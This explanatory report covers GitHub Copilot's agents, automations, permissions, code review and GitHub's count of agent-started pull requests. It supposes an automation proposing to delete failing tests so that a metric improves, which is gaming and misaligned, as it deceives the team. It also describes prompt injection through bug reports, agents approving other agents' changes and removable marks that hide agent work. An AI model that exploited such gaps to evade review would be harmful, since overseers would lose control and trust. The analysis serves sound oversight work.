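VS Code can also run agents in the background on the same computer, so a developer can debug with one while another rewrites the tests. Visual Studio Code's *Agent sessions and where agents run* lists the menu labels for the three kinds of session as Local, Copilot and Cloud. The label "Copilot" is unhelpful, since a developer can use Copilot in all three.

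### The cloud agent

The Copilot cloud agent, called "Copilot coding agent" in some of GitHub's material, works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, the service that runs projects' automated checks. A developer can close her laptop while it works. GitHub lists ten places where she can ask it for a pull request, including an issue, her phone and the form for creating a new repository.

In June 2026, the agent could work on only one repository and one branch at a time, and it opened one pull request per task. Each session had to finish within 59 minutes. GitHub advised breaking longer jobs into smaller ones.

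These limits make the cloud agent easier to contain than an agent on a laptop. But in June it could still read and edit files that administrators had listed for Copilot to ignore. A company that relied on those lists to protect sensitive code would have had to turn off the cloud agent for any repository containing such code.

On GitHub's website, a developer can first have the agent research the repository, write a plan and push changes to a branch, then open the pull request when she is satisfied. The agent can also join a pull request that a person started. According to GitHub, when someone with write access mentions @copilot in a comment, the agent pushes new commits to that pull request's branch by default.

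The cloud agent's work is easier to trace than that of local agents. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that the agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as a co-author. Each commit message links to a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use. If a developer commits agent mode's edits herself, the history may show only her name.

### Automations and code review

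An automation is a saved prompt with a trigger that starts the cloud agent without anyone asking each time. GitHub introduced automations on 2 June (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). They could run hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opened an issue or opened or updated a pull request. In August GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger. A team could have the agent look for failing tests every night, attempt a fix and leave a draft pull request for the morning.

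Nobody watches an automation while it runs, so its creator has to set the limits in advance. The creator chooses which tools it gets, so an automation that labels new issues doesn't have to be able to push code. GitHub bills the creator for every run, even if a colleague's action triggered it.

The main danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for the agent in text it reads, such as a bug report. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes two defences. Automations were available only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignored events triggered by people without write access. GitHub also attributes an automation's pull requests to its creator and doesn't let the creator approve them, so that one person can't use an automation to write a change and then approve it alone.

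The Copilot app also offers local automations, which run on the user's computer, so a nightly job won't run if the computer is off.

Copilot code review reads a pull request and comments on it, often with an edit that the developer can accept in one click. The critic in Copilot Fusion's Critique workflow instead comments on a draft before the developer receives the finished answer. In June, GitHub added a medium level of code review that uses a model with stronger reasoning. It also let administrators choose the level for each repository, so they could pay for closer review of a payment system than of a test page.

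The "Fix with Copilot" button sends a review comment to the cloud agent, so one Copilot product can comment on a change and another can revise it. Before Universe, Copilot code review could not approve a pull request.

### Agent HQ and other companies' agents

Agent HQ is GitHub's plan for hosting other companies' agents, not an agent or a program that anyone can install. The original press release, republished in KBI.Media's *GitHub Evolves Platform Into Agent HQ As Developer Growth Hits Record Highs* (2025), calls it a "vision". The most concrete part of the plan was "mission control", a common set of screens for assigning work to agents and following their progress on GitHub, in VS Code, on phones and in the terminal.

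Claude and Codex became available on GitHub to Pro+ and Enterprise subscribers in early February 2026, and GitHub (2026) extended them to Pro and Business subscribers on 26 February. A developer assigns an issue to Claude as she would to Copilot, and gets a pull request back. She can also assign one issue to all three agents and compare their solutions, though each session uses credits.

Since 9 June, GitHub has also scanned these agents' code for vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and unsafe dependencies, as it already did for its own cloud agent (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

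The agents differ more in their models and in how developers can correct them. In June, GitHub listed only OpenAI's models for Codex and only Anthropic's for Claude. Developers can send the Copilot cloud agent a correction while it is working, and it takes the correction into account after its current tool call. GitHub doesn't offer this for other companies' agents, so developers have to stop the session or wait for the pull request and comment there.

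Agent HQ has grown more slowly than GitHub suggested. In February 2026 GitHub was still working with Google, Cognition and xAI, three of the five companies it had named the previous October, and in June its documentation listed only Claude and Codex as supported. Also in June, GitHub introduced agent apps, a separate set of more specialised agents from companies such as PagerDuty and Sonar. Developers can assign issues to those as well.

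VS Code can also run Claude and Codex on the developer's own computer. Visual Studio Code's *Using third-party agents in VS Code* distinguishes these local sessions, which work directly on the developer's files, from the cloud versions. The same company's agent may therefore edit a folder on a laptop or open a pull request from a server, depending on what the developer selects in a menu.

### The app, the model picker and Copilot Fusion

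Three other Copilot products appear next to the agents and are easy to mistake for them.

The Copilot app is a workspace that GitHub built because developers running several agents had to track them across many windows. Its My Work view lists active sessions, issues, pull requests and automations from all of a developer's connected repositories. Developers can use the app to start an agent, read its changes, test them in a built-in terminal or browser, and open a pull request. GitHub (2026) made the app generally available on 17 June.

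The app also has canvases, which are shared pages for things like a plan or a browser session. The agent updates the page as it works, and the developer can reorder or edit the steps there instead of scrolling through a long chat.

The app runs on the user's computer, but the agents it displays may run there or in the cloud. Each local session works in its own copy of the code, called a worktree. Visual Studio Code's *Build with AI in VS Code* warns that a worktree is not a security boundary. A worktree keeps each session's changes separate but does not stop an agent from reading other files on the computer.

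The model picker only sets which model an agent calls. This is confusing because Claude is the name of both a model family and an agent. A developer who picks Claude Opus 5.5 in Copilot CLI uses GitHub's harness with Anthropic's model. If she assigns an issue to the Claude agent, she uses Anthropic's harness as well.

Copilot Fusion, like HydraFusion before it, supplies models to an agent and is not an agent itself. Switching Copilot CLI from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Fusion may change the quality and cost of the leap-year fix, but not where the agent runs, who started it, which files it may edit or what kind of output it returns.

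### From a Slack message to a merged fix

Developers can start a session with GitHub's cloud agent from a Slack thread. For example, if a customer support worker reports that the calendar rejects 29 February 2028, a developer can reply, mention @GitHub and ask for a fix. GitHub (2026) released this feature in public preview on 21 August for companies on the Business and Enterprise plans. An administrator must first allow the cloud agent.

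Anyone in a Slack conversation can add information, but only people with write access to the repository can make the agent change code. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* warns that the agent reads the entire thread and stores that context in its output. A customer's name in the thread could therefore end up in a pull request.

The agent can record the bug as an issue or start fixing it immediately. It works in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computer on GitHub's servers. When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request and posts a link in the conversation.

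The developer could also have started by assigning an issue to Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent then adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue. It reads the comments already on the issue but not later ones, so a colleague who remembers the year 2100 an hour afterwards has to mention it on the pull request. Teams that track their work in Jira or Linear can assign issues to the agent from there.

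The first approval lets the project's own automated checks run. By default, they don't run on the agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". The developer should read the changes before she clicks, because the checks may have access to passwords and the agent could have edited the files that control the checks. An administrator can turn off this approval requirement.

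Once the checks pass, Copilot code review can comment on the change. If it points out that the fix accepts 29 February 2100, the developer can ask @copilot to correct it, and the cloud agent pushes a second commit.

If the repository requires reviews, a person then has to approve the pull request. Because the request came from a shared channel, the pull request belongs to the Copilot app's identity, not the developer's, so without a further rule she could be the only person to approve a change she asked for. In August GitHub let administrators require one extra approval in such cases. In its announcement of the similar Microsoft Teams integration, GitHub (2026) gives the example of a repository that normally needs two approvals and would now need three. According to GitHub's later documentation for Slack, the extra approval is on by default, but only where the repository already requires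 at least one.

Finally, someone merges the fix, or Agent Merge does if a user has allowed it. Most of these approvals are settings that a company can change. In a repository that requires no reviews and runs its checks automatically, a fix could in principle get from Slack into the main version without anyone reading it.

### One task on three devices

The products are harder to tell apart when a task moves between them. A developer might start the leap-year fix in VS Code, continue it in the cloud when she leaves her desk, and approve it from her phone. Two agents do the work, though it may feel to her like one session with one agent.

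In the editor she used agent mode, which changed files on her laptop. When she moved the task to the cloud, the cloud agent took over, running on GitHub's servers. It made its own copy of the repository from GitHub, so it may not have had edits she hadn't pushed. It worked on a separate branch and produced a pull request.

Microsoft's accounts of this move conflict. In April 2026, Microsoft said the conversation history carries over between local and cloud environments, and the VS Code guide to agent sessions describes a "Continue In" command that does this. But the November version of Visual Studio Code's *Understand sessions and chats* states that local sessions don't carry over to cloud ones and that the developer should start a separate session. It isn't clear which was true in late October. If the history didn't carry over, she would have to explain the bug again, but a different agent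 finishes the job in both cases.

If she had started in a cloud sandbox, for example from the Copilot app, she would have kept the same session when she switched devices, because the agent and its files would have stayed on GitHub's servers.

A developer can also use GitHub's phone app to follow and direct an agent that keeps running on her computer, according to GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026). The computer has to stay awake, and Copilot CLI has a command to help with that.

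"Approved from a phone" can therefore mean two different things. With remote control, a developer might tap to allow the agent to run a command on her laptop. The agent can then continue, but she hasn't approved the code it writes. When she approves a pull request, she is vouching for the finished change, and her approval may be the last one it needs before someone can merge it. A company that wants a person to check every agent's work should require pull request approval, since a developer can allow dozens of commands without ever looking at the diff.

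## The Copilot and VS Code releases at Universe 2026

Besides Copilot Fusion, most of what GitHub released on 28 October was for developers who run more agents than they can easily track. New features let them follow one agent from several devices, give a group of agents a job across several repositories, and have agents start work when something happens in a project. Several of the larger features were still in preview.

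VS Code had its own release that day. Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* (2026) lists version 1.144 on 28 October, 1.145 on 4 November and 1.146 on 11 November. By mid-November, these weekly updates had changed some features that were unfinished at the conference.

### One session on several devices

Session continuity lets a developer start a cloud session on one device and continue it on another. In GitHub's (2026) example, a developer starts an agent from her phone during a morning meeting, directs it from VS Code at her desk and checks on it in a browser at lunch. Developers can also open sessions in the Copilot app or Copilot CLI, including sessions that began as direct messages in Slack or Microsoft Teams.

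Unlike remote control, which GitHub released in May, a cloud session doesn't need her own computer to stay awake.

The session has to start in the cloud. According to Microsoft's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), VS Code doesn't automatically copy uncommitted changes into the session, so she should commit and push any half-finished work first.

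It is unclear how finished this feature is. The notes for version 1.144 list cloud sessions as available on paid Copilot plans, with no preview label, but the notes for 1.145, a week later, describe them as experimental.

For work that has to stay on a company's own machines, Microsoft built the Agent Host, a process that runs agents separately from VS Code's windows. Previously, an agent session stopped when the developer closed the program she had started it from. What she can close now depends on where the agent runs:

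| Where the agent runs | What she can close | What has to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer, through the Agent Host | The project's window | Her computer and the Agent Host |
| Another machine, through its Agent Host | VS Code on her laptop | The other machine and its Agent Host |
| GitHub's cloud | VS Code and her laptop | None of her machines |

She can also use her phone to start a new task on her development machine, once she has run a command there that connects its Agent Host to GitHub.

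Microsoft also published version 1.0 of the Agent Host Protocol, the set of rules VS Code uses to communicate with agents. The protocol is open, so other companies can build their own screens for following Copilot's agents or connect their own agents to VS Code. Microsoft offers code libraries for it in six programming languages. The open protocol continues the strategy behind Agent HQ.

### Projects that span several repositories

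A product's code is often split between repositories. A calendar service, for example, might keep its server, website and phone app in separate repositories, so adding support for time zones would mean changing all three.

The Copilot app could already list sessions from many repositories, but each session worked in its own copy of one branch, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* reported. Developers had to divide the job themselves, start an agent for each part and make sure the agents' work fitted together.

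Copilot does that coordination in Copilot Projects, which GitHub (2026) released in public preview. She describes the goal, adds the three repositories and any other useful material, such as a design or a Slack thread, and chooses the models and tools. Copilot then determines how many agents are needed, runs them, and returns results such as pull requests for her to review. Constantin reports that the agents work in parallel sessions that Copilot manages.

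Coordinating this work is harder than starting several agents at once. The server might store a time zone as "Europe/Paris" while the phone app expects a number of hours, and each change could still pass its own repository's tests. Each pull request belongs to one repository, so the feature would need at least three. If someone releases the website's change before the server's, users may see errors. GitHub's announcement contains no test results on how well Copilot handles such problems.

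Because Copilot decides how many agents to run, a project's cost may be even harder to predict than that of a single Fusion request. One project request can also now lead to several agent-started pull requests, so a rise in GitHub's count of them after October won't necessarily mean that developers gave agents more jobs.

Teams that need a job to run the same way every time can use dynamic workflows, which GitHub added to Copilot CLI and the Copilot app four weeks before Universe. *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) defines a dynamic workflow as a program that combines automated steps with work by agents. When a service fails, for example, the program could collect the logs, assign a separate agent to each system and combine the agents' findings. The developer sets the order of the steps in code and leaves only the analysis to the agents, whereas in a project Copilot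 plans the work itself.

### Automations that propose their own improvements

An automation can become much less useful within a month. Before Universe, someone had to notice the decline and rewrite the prompt. GitHub says automations can now learn from their outcomes and propose improvements to themselves, and Constantin adds that developers approve the changes.

An automation that labels new bug reports might keep marking calendar complaints as billing problems. If colleagues correct the label each time, the automation might propose adding a line to its instructions that distinguishes calendar dates from payment dates.

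The approval step matters because a measurable outcome can be a poor guide to what a team wants. An automation that tries to reduce the number of failing tests might propose deleting the tests that fail most often, which would lower the number but make the software worse. A person can catch this only if they review the proposal rather than accept every suggestion.

GitHub was also rolling out shared automations on 28 October. Until then, an automation belonged to the person who created it. Shared automations are visible to everyone with access to the repository and act as Copilot, so a team no longer has to depend on one colleague's account.

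However, the change may weaken the rule in GitHub's *About automations* that creators can't approve pull requests from their own automations. If a shared automation opens a pull request as Copilot, that rule presumably no longer stops its creator from approving it. A team should check whether its repository requires another approval, as with pull requests that start in Slack.

Developers can now create cloud automations in VS Code. The feature was a preview in version 1.144, though Microsoft turned it on by default. Developers can filter the events that start an automation, for example so that it runs only when someone assigns them an issue labeled "calendar". Version 1.145 added custom schedules written in cron, a compact notation for repeating times, but only for automations that run on the user's computer.

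GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source project from the company's research group, became generally available around the same time. Teams can use it for similar recurring work, such as sorting issues, finding out why an automated check failed and updating documentation.

### A common harness in VS Code

By Universe, new agent sessions in VS Code ran by default on the Copilot harness, which also runs Copilot CLI, the Copilot app, cloud sessions and code review. VS Code sessions previously ran on the editor's own Local harness, so the same request could produce different behaviour in the editor and the terminal. A company can now write instructions for its agents once and use them in all these products.

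This also makes Fusion's benchmark results somewhat more relevant to VS Code users, because Artificial Analysis ran its test in Copilot CLI. An agent may still have different tools in the editor, so the results may not transfer exactly.

Microsoft seems to be phasing out the Local harness. In version 1.145 it removed that harness's tools for installing extensions, running VS Code commands and creating new workspaces. It also published a guide for moving to the Copilot harness and asked users to report anything that prevents their organisations from switching.

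One reason to stay with the old harness was control over individual edits. The new harness offers similar control through the experimental working set, where VS Code lists the agent's pending changes and the developer can keep or undo each one. But the list includes only edits that the agent makes with its editing tools. If the agent runs a terminal command that rewrites twenty files, those changes don't appear, so the developer still needs to read the full diff before committing.

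Copilot Memory now works in these sessions too. An agent can store a fact about a repository, such as where the calendar keeps its date tests, and recall it in a later session, so developers don't have to repeat it. Copilot shares these facts with other people who have access to the repository, so a wrong one could mislead a colleague's agent. Memory is on by default, and users can review and delete what it has stored.

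The notes for version 1.145 also list a setting, added by the outside contributor Spencer Schoenberg, that turns off the line naming Copilot as a co-author of a commit. Without that line, outsiders have a harder time detecting and counting agents' work.

By then, people running many agents had trouble deciding which one to deal with first. Version 1.146 shows which sessions need attention soonest, according to GitHub. The same week, GitHub let people use the Copilot app with repositories on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines.

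### Comparing models and agents

A developer who isn't sure which model to use can run the same prompt on several models and harnesses at once in VS Code's Agents window and compare the results side by side. She can ask a judge model to recommend one, or choose "Synthesize" to combine ideas from the other attempts. GitHub described the feature as a preview.

This comparison happens before the developer opens a pull request, unlike assigning one issue to several agents on GitHub. Version 1.144 made it work in projects that aren't on GitHub. She can also run it without any code, for instance to compare proposed designs, but in that case she can't use the judge or combine answers.

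The feature is closer to OpenRouter's panel than to any of Copilot Fusion's workflows, because several models each do the whole task and another can merge their work. It has the panel's drawbacks for coding, so it makes most sense for an important decision early in a job, such as how the calendar should store time zones.

One comparison also can't show which model is better in general. If two models each solve 70% of a team's tasks and their failures are independent, one will succeed and the other will fail on 42% of the tasks. A team that switched models after each such result would mostly be responding to chance.

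Version 1.145 added a preview feature that lets a developer open a nested session, a side conversation within her main one, that uses a different harness. For example, she can ask Claude to review a plan that Copilot wrote. Nested sessions previously had to use the main session's harness, so to get a second opinion from another one, she had to start a separate session and keep track of both.

According to the notes for version 1.144, the 30% discount on Copilot Fusion ran through 30 November. Unless GitHub has extended it, customers now pay the standard rates. The notes also list High and Max as available on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, so subscribers to the $10 Pro plan get only Standard. Fusion also selects the reasoning effort for each request.

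### What agents may do without asking

Assisted permissions became generally available for Copilot sessions in version 1.144. A language model rates the risk of each tool call and approves those it rates as low-risk. The developer decides on the rest, including calls whose risk the model can't determine. This spares developers the tedium of approving every command without giving the agent full autonomy, which can lead to damage before anyone notices.

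Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls while fixing the leap-year bug, and 190 of them only read files or run tests. If the model rates the calls correctly, the developer has to answer only ten requests and can read each one properly. If she had to answer all 200, she might soon approve them by habit. But the model can make mistakes, and it may miss a harmful command hidden in an ordinary-looking script.

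A sandbox gives firmer protection because it limits what a command can reach, even if someone wrongly approved it. Organisations can require a sandbox, and if a computer can't run it, VS Code 1.145 displays the reason it blocked the agent's terminal commands and a suggested fix.

That version also fixed a serious fault in another company control. Agents can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to programs and data, and a company can restrict agents to MCP servers on an approved list. If VS Code failed to refresh that policy, for example because of a network error, it removed the restriction until the next successful refresh, even if the administrator had set everything correctly. VS Code now keeps the last policy it received.

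Copilot also gained computer use, which lets it read what is on the screen in a desktop program, click its controls and type text, so it can work with programs that have no command line or other interface for software. GitHub's example is an expense report. The feature was in public preview in the Copilot app for macOS and Windows, and Microsoft labelled it experimental in VS Code.

In the app, Copilot asks for approval before it controls a program, and companies can turn the feature off. Approval for a program is much broader than approval for a single command. A developer can undo an agent's bad edit to the calendar's code by going back to an earlier commit, but if the agent submits the wrong expense claim, she may have to ask the finance department to reverse it.

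Copilot connectors are a simpler option for popular online services such as Slack and Notion. They bring information from these services into a session through MCP servers that GitHub manages, so developers no longer have to set up the connection themselves. Connectors were in preview on every Copilot plan, but companies on Business and Enterprise plans had to enable preview features first.

### Code review that can approve changes

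GitHub had already improved Copilot's code review in September. The tool could now run commands to test a change, and it closed its own comments once a developer had addressed them. Its Lite reviews also began to combine findings from several agents.

At Universe, GitHub added the Max level for the most thorough reviews. Copilot can now also approve a pull request that it considers ready to merge.

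Approval is the more important change. If a repository accepts Copilot's approval in place of a colleague's, an agent can write a change and Copilot can approve it without anyone reading the code. The agent and Copilot may use the same model. To save time, a team could accept Copilot's approval for small changes and still require a person's for changes to the login system or anything that handles payments.

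GitHub also released a public preview of a security extension for the Copilot app. Developers can use it to work through their repository's security alerts and start an agent to fix one.

### Copilot's agent runtime in Foundry

Microsoft also began offering Copilot's technology to companies that want to build their own agents. Satya Nadella announced that the unified system running Copilot's agents is now in Foundry, which Constantin describes as Microsoft's managed service for building long-running agents.

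Companies could already build on Copilot's software with the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for programmers. In a managed service, Microsoft would presumably also run the servers, so an insurer could build an agent that works through claims for several days without maintaining servers itself.

There is less evidence for this release than for the others. It comes from a short statement in a LinkedIn post by Microsoft's chief executive, who said the system was available "now" but did not say whether it was a preview. GitHub and Microsoft document the agents inside Copilot in much more detail.

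### What followed at Ignite

Microsoft held Ignite, its conference for business customers, three weeks later. On 17 November, GitHub announced adaptive effort and secret detection for Copilot code review. Adaptive effort presumably adjusts the depth of a review to the change, so teams would not have to pay for a Max review of a spelling correction. Secret detection looks for passwords and access keys left in the code by mistake.

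GitHub also added the outcomes of Copilot's reviews to each repository's statistics page. This could help a team find out whether developers act on the comments, which would be useful to know before letting Copilot approve anything.

Copilot Evals entered public preview the same day. Evals are repeatable tests of how well an AI system performs a set of tasks. They are a better basis for choosing a model than a single side-by-side comparison, if a team has enough tasks with known answers.

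Other releases were for companies that already use Microsoft's systems. A preview feature lets Copilot CLI users sign in through Entra, Microsoft's service for managing employees' accounts, and administrators can monitor Copilot's activity through Microsoft Agent 365. GitHub also had new releases for the JetBrains editors and the Copilot app.

In the headlines it listed with its Fusion update that day, GitHub did not announce that Copilot Projects, computer use or model comparison had left preview. Companies that held off for finished versions were probably still waiting after Ignite.

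## What GitHub counts as a pull request started by an agent

GitHub reported on 28 October that more than 40% of pull requests on its platform in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

The figures come from GitHub's Octoverse report, which uses the company's own records for the 12 months to 30 September. They include any agent that GitHub could detect, not only Copilot's. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the share measures how many pull requests had a first draft from a detectable agent, not how many lines of code agents wrote. "First draft" here means the first version of the change, not an unfinished pull request opened with GitHub's draft option. GitHub calls the share a lower bound because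 it can't recognise every agent, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026).

Longport's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"*, citing a report by The Information, gives about 4 million agent-started pull requests for September 2025 and more than 17 million for March 2026. The number roughly quadrupled in those six months and grew sixfold in the next six.

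The rise accelerated around June. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub mentioned better models, a wider range of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but did not attribute the rise to any one factor. NEWSru.co.il links the rise to agents that began working in the cloud for several days at a time.

### What the figures imply about the total

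Since 110 million is more than 40% of September's pull requests, there were fewer than 275 million in total. A sixth of 110 million is about 18 million, and if that was 17% of March's total, there were about 108 million pull requests in March.

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-started | about 18 million | 110 million |
| Share of all pull requests | 17% | more than 40% |
| All pull requests | about 108 million | fewer than 275 million |
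| No agent detected | about 90 million | fewer than 165 million |

Only the 110 million and the two percentages come directly from GitHub, and all three are rounded. "More than 40%" could mean 40.1% or 44%. At 44%, September's total would be 250 million pull requests, and GitHub would have detected no agent in 140 million of them. If "about six times" means 5.5 to 6.5 times and 17% means 16.5% to 17.5%, March's total was between 97 million and 121 million.

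Two earlier figures support this range. Longport's figure of 17 million for March would put that month's total at about 100 million. In April, GitHub (2026) reported that merged pull requests had peaked at 90 million a month, which is plausible if developers and agents were opening slightly over 100 million a month.

September's total also fits GitHub's annual figure of 1.3 billion merged pull requests. If nearly nine in ten of September's pull requests were merged, that month contributed up to 240 million, which leaves an average of about 96 million for each of the other eleven months.

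The bottom row of the table is the most surprising, because pull requests without a detected agent seem to have increased by half or more in six months. Rounding can't explain this increase. Even at the top of the range for March, there were about 101 million such pull requests. If that number had stayed the same, agents would have started 52% of September's pull requests, which GitHub would hardly have described as "more than 40%".

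Agents therefore did not gain their share by replacing a fixed amount of human work. Some of the other growth may have come from new programmers, or from people who work faster with chat and completion. Some was probably agents' work that GitHub failed to detect. If September's total was close to 275 million and undetected agents started half of the 75 million additional pull requests in the bottom row, then agents started about 54% of September's pull requests, not 40%.

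### The marks that agents leave

Neither EconoTimes nor NEWSru.co.il explains how GitHub detects an agent. Outside researchers rely on marks that agents leave in public projects. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used a list of such marks for more than 50 agents.

The most common sign of an agent in a commit is a line that names it as co-author, with the developer as the main author. Less often, the agent is listed as the author, or the commit message includes a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Some agents give their branches recognisable names, and some have their own GitHub accounts. GitHub can presumably also use internal records, such as which app opened a pull request in a private project.

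Developers can turn many of these marks off. Codex adds a co-author line to its commits by default, but a developer can remove it by leaving one setting blank (Vaughan, 2026, *Agentic Very Much*). Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents' pull requests in public projects, warns that marks can also disappear in a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Anyone who looks for marks in a project's main version after the merge may therefore miss them. GitHub can avoid this problem by checking a pull request when it is opened.

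If a pull request has no mark showing that an agent started it, the only evidence left is the style of the work. Vaughan cites a study by Ghaleb of 33,580 pull requests from five agents, in which software identified the responsible agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 combines the share of cases a system finds with how often its identifications are right.) But all of those pull requests came from agents, and telling Claude's work from Codex's is a different task from telling an agent's work from a person's, especially if a person has edited the agent's work.

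Because GitHub's count depends on the marks agents leave, the share it reports can rise even if agents write no more first drafts than before. Claude Code signs its commits by default and some other tools don't, as Sharma (2026) notes in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, so the share rises when developers switch to Claude Code from an agent that leaves no mark. It also rises if GitHub gets better at recognising agents.

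Some evidence suggests that GitHub kept its definition stable. In April, The Information reported a March figure of more than 17 million, close to the 18 million that October's report implies. So GitHub probably didn't recount March in a very different way, though it may since have learned to recognise newer tools. The rise from 17% to more than 40% in six months is also too large to attribute to changes in detection alone without evidence of a major change in method.

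### Borderline cases

Suppose an agent opens a pull request for the leap-year fix, and the developer then rewrites every line. The pull request still counts because an agent wrote the first draft. If she instead rewrites the agent's code on her laptop and commits only her own version, GitHub may have no record of the agent's involvement, in which case the pull request doesn't count.

If agent mode writes a fix on a developer's laptop and she commits it under her own name, the pull request should count, but GitHub may be unable to detect the agent.

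Code completion is easier to classify. A developer who accepts suggestions for half the lines is still writing the first draft herself, and no agent has taken on the task. Robbes and colleagues also point out that completion leaves no explicit trace in a repository.

Dependency bots usually don't use a language model. Dependabot, for example, opens a pull request to change the version number when a project uses an old version of a library. Amplifying counts such bots separately from AI agents, and GitHub probably does too.

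Even if GitHub included bots such as Dependabot and Renovate, the share would change very little. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found that in 30 days around March, Dependabot opened about 403,000 pull requests and Renovate about 120,000. Together, these are about 0.5% of the estimated total for March. The counts probably cover only public projects, but even if private projects had five times as many, the bots' share would be only about 3%.

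The hardest case is a pull request that a person opens but that contains commits signed by an agent. If Claude Code wrote the fix and the developer only opened the pull request, it fits GitHub's definition, which depends on who wrote the first draft. Rojas's headline about agents "opening" 110 million pull requests is therefore too narrow.

A developer might write nine commits herself and ask Claude Code to correct a spelling mistake in the tenth. The pull request then has the agent's signature, although she wrote the first draft. The same problem arises when she opens a pull request and later asks Copilot to add a test. If GitHub counts every pull request with an agent's signature, it includes some that don't meet its own definition.

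Errors of this kind weaken the claim that 40% is a minimum. Suppose agents wrote the first drafts of 50 out of 100 pull requests. If GitHub misses 12 of those and wrongly includes 2 others, it counts 40, which is still too low. The count is too high only if GitHub wrongly includes more pull requests than it misses. That seems unlikely because developers can easily hide an agent's work, but GitHub would have to publish its error rates for anyone to be sure.

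One job can also count several times. If a developer assigns the leap-year bug to Copilot, Claude and Codex, all three pull requests count, even if she keeps only the best fix.

### What the 40% does not measure

The figure measures the share of pull requests that agents start, not the share of code that AI writes. Each pull request counts once, whether it changes one line or ten thousand. If agents start 40 of 100 pull requests and theirs average 300 lines while the others average 100, agents' pull requests contain two thirds of the lines. If the averages are reversed, they contain 18%. Even counting lines wouldn't give AI's exact share, because people rewrite some of the lines in agents' pull requests and use AI completion for some of the lines in their own. Developers working alone often push code straight to the main version without a pull request, so the figure leaves that code out.

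The figure also counts pull requests whether or not they were merged. GitHub reports fairly similar merge rates for pull requests with and without agents, so agents probably also started close to 40% of merged pull requests.

Agents did not do all this work alone either. A person may have planned the work, corrected the agent halfway through or edited the result, although some changes do arrive for review "untouched by human hands", as Rojas describes. Reviewers also often send the work back. In one example from *AIDev* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, Copilot opened a pull request, a person commented on it and Copilot revised the code in a further commit. GitHub detected no agent in nearly 60% of September's pull requests, although Rojas calls using agents the default way to write software on GitHub.

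Finally, the 40% does not measure Copilot's popularity. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counts roughly 2.1 million marked pull requests in public projects in the last full week of October. Copilot's cloud agent accounts for about 13,000 of them, or 0.6%, and Claude Code for 1.6 million. These numbers leave out private projects, where companies do most of their work, and much of what Copilot does on developers' own computers. Still, Copilot's agents could hardly account for most of GitHub's 110 million unless they were far more common in private projects than in public ones.

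According to a separate GitHub figure reported by NEWSru.co.il, 55% of Copilot's monthly users now use its agent features, up from 35% a year earlier. This is a share of users, so it presumably includes people who tried agent mode once and never opened a pull request.

News headlines tend to omit that GitHub counts only agents it can detect and that the agent may have written only the first draft. Constantin's "agents start 40% of pull requests" is a fair summary, but it leaves out both facts.

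### Agents' pull requests change more files

About 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, according to Rojas, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. This may mean more work for reviewers, but a fix in one file and a test in another count the same here as a change to forty files.

The difference also doesn't show that agents make a given change larger than a person would. Developers choose which tasks to give agents. They may correct a spelling mistake themselves and assign a new feature to an agent, and the feature would affect several files whoever wrote it. If GitHub counts dependency bots' pull requests among those without agents, their small edits also lower that group's figure.

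Undetected agents have the opposite effect. If they wrote a fifth of the pull requests in the comparison group, and 87% of those changed several files, the figure for the rest would be 77%, not 79%. The real gap between agents and people would then be slightly wider than GitHub reports. Robbes and colleagues similarly found that commits agents helped with were larger than those people wrote alone, but they too were comparing different tasks.

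### Agent configuration files

GitHub also compared new repositories with and without an agent configuration file. Some of these files contain settings, such as which commands the agent may run without asking. Others contain instructions in ordinary language. The calendar project's instructions might be to run the date tests before every commit and never to edit the payment code. The harness gives these instructions to the model at the start of each session, so developers don't have to repeat them.

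The two most common instruction files are AGENTS.md, which many agents can read, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code. Sharma, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used GitHub's code search to count them in public repositories, excluding forks and archived projects. On 27 November he found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, about 70 times as many as in August 2025, and 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Large projects often have several of these files, so the number of repositories is smaller: 719,000 had an AGENTS.md file in their top-level folder.

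Well-known projects have adopted instruction files too. Of the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 52 had one in November, up from 47 in September. Linux was among those that had added one.

Agents also help write these files. Sharma looked at the commits that changed them in those 52 projects, excluding one project with an unusually large number of AI-written commits. The share with an agent's mark rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026. But an agent won't necessarily follow a written instruction. The model reads the file along with everything else in the session and may still edit the payment code.

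A configuration file is good evidence that a project uses agents, but it can't show which pull requests they started. An agent can also work in a repository without a configuration file, so Rojas's description of the file as the first step in turning a prompt into code is misleading.

Among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file had on average eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub calls this a correlation, not proof that agents caused the difference. People create many repositories for homework, experiments or ideas that they drop the same day, and they are unlikely to write instructions for an agent in those.

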